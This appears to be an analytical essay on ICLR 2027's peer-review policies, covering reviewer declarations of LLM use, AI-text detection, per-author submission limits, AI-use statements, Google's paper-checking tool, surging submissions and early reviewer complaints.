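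The rule also makes AI text easier to detect. Shan and colleagues found that a detector can mistake a polished human draft for generated text, so a flag on a finished review doesn't show which of the two it is. But reviewers are not allowed to use a model at all for the original assessment, so a detector run on that assessment only has to distinguish unaided human writing from AI text. Pangram's detector did this very well on ICLR's 2022 reviews. The main weakness would be short assessments, because some reviewers will submit only a few lines of notes.

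A reviewer whose finished review is flagged also has fewer excuses. A reviewer who left the text box empty and says they only polished the review is now admitting to breaking the rule, because polishing also requires an original assessment.

The policy doesn't define a substantial mismatch. A reviewer might ask a model about a suspicious equation, check the answer by hand, and then revise the review to point out a serious error that the first assessment missed. The change would improve the review, and the record of the conversation would show how it came about, but the reviewer can't be sure in advance that the chairs would accept it.

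### How a reviewer could get round the rule

The simplest way around the rule is to leave the declaration box empty. ICLR can then rely only on the detectors and the quality of the review, as it did in 2026. Some reviewers will probably do this, as some at ICML used a model despite an outright ban.

A more careful cheat could work backwards by having a model write the review, spending five minutes summarising its points by hand, and submitting the summary as the original assessment. The summary would match the review, and a detector should label it as human-written because a human wrote it. The reviewer would also have to leave the first conversation out of the record, and ICLR has no obvious way to tell that it is missing. The policy doesn't require reviewers to submit the assessment before they open a chatbot, and even if it did, they could use one first without disclosing it.

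The extra work therefore falls mainly on honest users, since someone who secretly generates the whole review files no paperwork. Someone who wants help with English grammar has to hand over a draft and a chat log, and risks being accused of a mismatch if the model changed too much. The chairs wouldn't consider this a flaw, since they openly want people to skip the model, but it may lead some honest users to stop disclosing.

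Someone also has to read the assessments. The policy mentions senior area chairs and program chairs, but they already had far too many reviews in 2026 to compare each one with its assessment by hand. Software could pick out the largest mismatches, or the chairs could read an assessment only after a complaint or a detector flag.

The 2027 penalties are better suited to reluctant reviewers than removal from the pool, the only penalty mentioned in the 2026 retrospective. The chairs may desk-reject all of a reviewer's papers or restrict that person's submissions to future conferences. Restrictions can affect reviewers who have no paper under review that year. Both penalties also apply to false claims generated by a model and to reviews that are "otherwise low quality", so the chairs can punish a bad review without proving who wrote it.

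### Limits on submissions

ICLR's author guide for 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have had at least one paper accepted at any of 25 listed conferences and journals in machine learning, language technology, computer vision, robotics and general AI.

ICLR flags papers over either limit while authors are submitting abstracts. If an author is still over the limit at the full deadline, the organisers desk-reject the excess papers at random. This can hurt people who followed the rule. If a student submits one paper alone and another with a friend, and neither is qualified, the draw may remove the joint paper, even if it was the friend's only submission.

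The program chairs explained the limits in ICLR's post of 2 September 2026. Papers need expert reviewers, but the field is growing so fast that newcomers far outnumber experienced researchers. AI adds to the problem by letting people produce what the chairs call "paper-shaped objects" without being able to check the main claims. The chairs say established researchers also feel pressure to use these tools to publish more.

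They supported the one-paper limit with data from 2026:

- About 20% of submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers.
- About 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors who had submitted several such papers.
- The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of them.
- The rest had about half the acceptance rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

The chairs add that many papers in this group were excellent. If the 20% refers to the official total of 19,525 submissions, the acceptance rates excluding desk rejections are roughly 15% for the group and 31% for other papers. About 450 of the 5,355 accepted papers would then have had no reviewer among their authors.

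The data are imperfect evidence for the new limit. The 2027 limit applies only to papers with no qualified author, but the chairs identified these papers by comparing author lists with the final list of reviewers. The 20% can therefore include papers by qualified people who never registered or who tried to register after the lists closed. The desk rejections are also weak evidence of poor quality, because in 2026 the chairs could desk-reject a paper for having no qualified author registered to review.

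The numbers don't fit ICLR's earlier totals well either. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, but the retrospective reported only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. Perhaps the chairs included submissions they had removed before the official count, such as papers in the wrong format.

The lower acceptance rate is better evidence, but the limit would not have reduced the 2026 workload much. Only 8% of all submissions (40% of the 20%) had authors with several such papers. If those authors had submitted two each, with no overlap between teams, a limit of one would have removed about 4% of submissions. The chairs expected the group to be much larger in 2027, which would make the limit more useful.

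The limit of 20 affects even fewer people. According to the chairs, fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, many of them had unusually low acceptance rates, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers and say they could have defended a much lower limit. They didn't set one because junior researchers often can't control how many papers the head of their group expects to be named on, and because the rule came at short notice.

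Twenty papers need about 80 reviews, but the minimum reviewing duties are the same as in 2026. Read literally, they let the head of a large group meet the requirement for all 20 papers by doing six reviews, as long as no co-author is on more than two of the papers. A duty that grew with the number of papers would do more to ease the shortage of reviewers than a cap that almost nobody reaches.

### Who pays for the limits

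The chairs concede that the limits will hurt some good researchers. An established biologist who has published only in biology journals counts as a new author. So does a doctoral student whose earlier papers were all rejected, even if the reviews were careless. A student who lost two good papers to bad reviews in 2026 and has no other publications can resubmit only one of them without a qualified co-author. I think this is the most serious objection to the limit, because a rule meant to help fix poor reviewing also restricts people whom poor reviewing has already harmed.

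Such a student could get around this by adding a qualified researcher who did none of the work. The chairs acknowledge this incentive for "gift authorship", say they are watching for it, and ask people to report it. The 20-paper limit at least restricts how many papers one person can lend their name to, and authors cannot add anyone after the abstract deadline.

The chairs judged that these drawbacks were smaller than the burden everyone else would bear if nothing changed. They may be right, but they have not published an estimate of how many good papers the limits would exclude. They promise to share data on the results with other conferences.

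### Names and AI-use statements

ICLR also wants authors to think harder before they submit. After the decisions, it still publishes the names on every paper, including rejected ones. If a paper is withdrawn, it publishes the names immediately. The chairs think this is especially valuable now because people should be willing to stand behind a paper they ask others to read. In the call for papers, they remind first-time submitters of this policy and tell anyone who isn't completely certain that their paper is correct to keep working. They ask experienced researchers for their "slow science" instead of more papers of the usual kind.

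This should discourage people who care about their reputation in the field, but it will have less effect on someone who wants one line on a CV and never expects to submit again. It is also rather one-sided, since an author's name stays permanently beside a careless review while the reviewer remains anonymous.

Every paper must now include a statement on its authors' use of AI, and this statement doesn't count towards the page limit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose some uses of AI, including proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only encourages them to disclose others, including drafting parts of the paper, editing it for readability, writing code and finding related work. The two groups partly overlap, because implementing a method usually means writing code.

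In the sample statement, authors also list the required tasks for which they did *not* use AI. This makes it harder to obscure how they used it with a vague sentence about "assistance". A statement that no model helped with the proofs is specific, and could count as misrepresentation if it is false.

But a text detector can do little to enforce the policy. Detectors analyse wording, and authors don't have to disclose that a model drafted their text, so a paper could score 100% on Pangram and still comply. A detector also wouldn't reveal that a model had produced the main proof in a paper written entirely by people. The organisers would need other evidence, such as an error that the authors can't explain.

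### Google's tool for authors

A week before the abstract deadline, the chairs offered authors an AI reviewer for their papers. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that looks for mistakes in proofs, weaknesses in experiments and unclear writing. Authors could use it from 11 to 18 September, which left them at least a week to make changes before the paper deadline.

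Each author could submit one paper to the tool, and each paper could be submitted only once. The author uploaded a PDF to OpenReview and ticked a box, and comments typically arrived within 12 hours. Only the authors could see the comments, not reviewers, area chairs or program chairs, and the conference did not use the tool in reviewing. Google promised not to train models on the papers and to delete them within seven days of the programme's end. The reviewer policy does not name a service with similar guarantees for reviewers.

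Many authors who used the tool at earlier conferences liked it. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. These figures cover only people who chose to use the tool and answer a survey. They don't measure how many correct passages the tool marked as wrong, which Andreas and colleagues warn can happen.

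I think it helps to give the AI's criticism to authors first, because they know the paper and can dismiss a false objection in a minute. Answering the same objection in a review may take them a week of experiments. The tool may also make weak papers look more finished, which would make the reviewers' job harder.

### Nearly three times as many papers

Submissions grew despite the limits. On 8 October, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra wrote on Mastodon that ICLR had received 60,000. Hiemstra (2026) attached a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou gave a more exact figure, 55,972, and described it as more than all previous years combined.

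Neither number is official, and it is unclear whether the count includes papers that ICLR later removed. Zhou's comparison is still plausible, because Demetrio and colleagues' collection and the 2026 total add up to about 52,000 papers since 2018, with only the small early conferences missing.

If the figure of 55,972 submissions for 2027 is right, submissions rose to 2.9 times the 2026 total. At four reviews per paper, ICLR would need about 224,000 reviews. If each reviewer wrote as many as the 2026 average, that would require about 53,000 reviewers, roughly three times the number who submitted reviews in 2026.

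Reciprocal reviewing cannot close the gap by itself. If a share *s* of papers has no qualified author, and every other paper supplies one different person who writes the minimum of three reviews, then:

reviews supplied per submission = 3 × (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 20%, that gives 2.4 of the four reviews each submission needs, and at 40% only 1.8.

Hiemstra calls the number crazy and using AI reviewers "completely insane". Hiemstra suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead. Invitations would end the reviewing problem and, Hiemstra argues, could improve the representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries. They would also give the organisers much more power over whose work gets attention, and an unknown student with a good paper might never be invited.

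The chairs also had less time than the year before. The July author guide gave 9 December as the decision date, but the call for papers and ICLR's home page now give 16 December.

| | 2026 conference, as planned | 2027 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Paper deadline | 24 September | 25 September |
| Reviews released | 11 November | 5 November |
| Discussion with authors ends | 3 December | 18 November |
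| Decisions | 22 January | 16 December |

The period between the paper deadline and the release of reviews shrank from 48 days to 41. Area chairs and program chairs have four weeks after the discussion to reach decisions, down from seven. More papers and less time increase the temptation to use a chatbot, regardless of the rules.

### The complaints of November 2026

Authors were posting odd reviews again within days. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), collects several of them. Hanchen Li of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that a reviewer had asked for an explanation of "standard deviation", a term from school statistics. The post didn't include the full review, so the reviewer may have had a reasonable question about how the paper used the term.

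Ravid Shwartz Ziv posted three supposed reviews of one paper. The first two were almost identical, and the third began with a chatbot's cheerful introduction. The post reads like a joke about ICLR reviews, and I would not count it as evidence, although 机器之心 treats it as a real case.

Konstantin Grotov's complaint bears directly on the new rules. Grotov disclosed AI help with the writing, as ICLR asks, and received a review that mainly objected to the use of AI. Grotov accepts that reviewers may raise the subject, but wants them to explain how using AI damaged the paper. If reviewers mark papers down for honest statements about AI use, authors will write less honest ones, and the chairs will struggle to notice.

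Another reviewer admitted not having the background to judge a paper by Artur Chakhvadze. Chakhvadze preferred this to confident reviews from people who don't know the basics of the subject, and blamed the assignment process. Such mismatches are probably common because there are so many papers to assign. AI doesn't cause them, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a paper has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot about it.

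Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin argues more generally that a language model can list a hundred limitations of any paper, even the best ever written, but seems unable to tell an ordinary limitation from a flaw that should sink the paper. Another researcher proposed telling them apart by asking whether fixing the problem would change the paper's main conclusion. Fixing a broken step in the central proof would, while adding a missing experiment on a fourth dataset usually would not.

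The original assessments could help here, because a reviewer who writes a few honest lines will probably mention the one or two problems that mattered. If the final review adds twenty more, a senior area chair can see which ones the reviewer considered important. Authors can't make this comparison because ICLR doesn't show them the assessment.

These are individual accounts, mostly without the full review, and they can't show whether machine-written reviews have become more or less common since 2025. No one seems to have published a scan of all the 2027 reviews. Even a repeat of Pangram's scan wouldn't answer the main question, because only ICLR can see which reviewers disclosed their use of a model and submitted an assessment of their own. The most informative number ICLR could publish is how many of the reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated had an empty text box.

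In 2025, the chairs responded publicly eight days after the reviews came out. As of 24 November 2026, nearly three weeks after that year's release, they had not used ICLR's blog to answer the new complaints or to publish their promised post on reviewers who delegate their work to AI. The newest post on the blog was still the September announcement of Google's tool.
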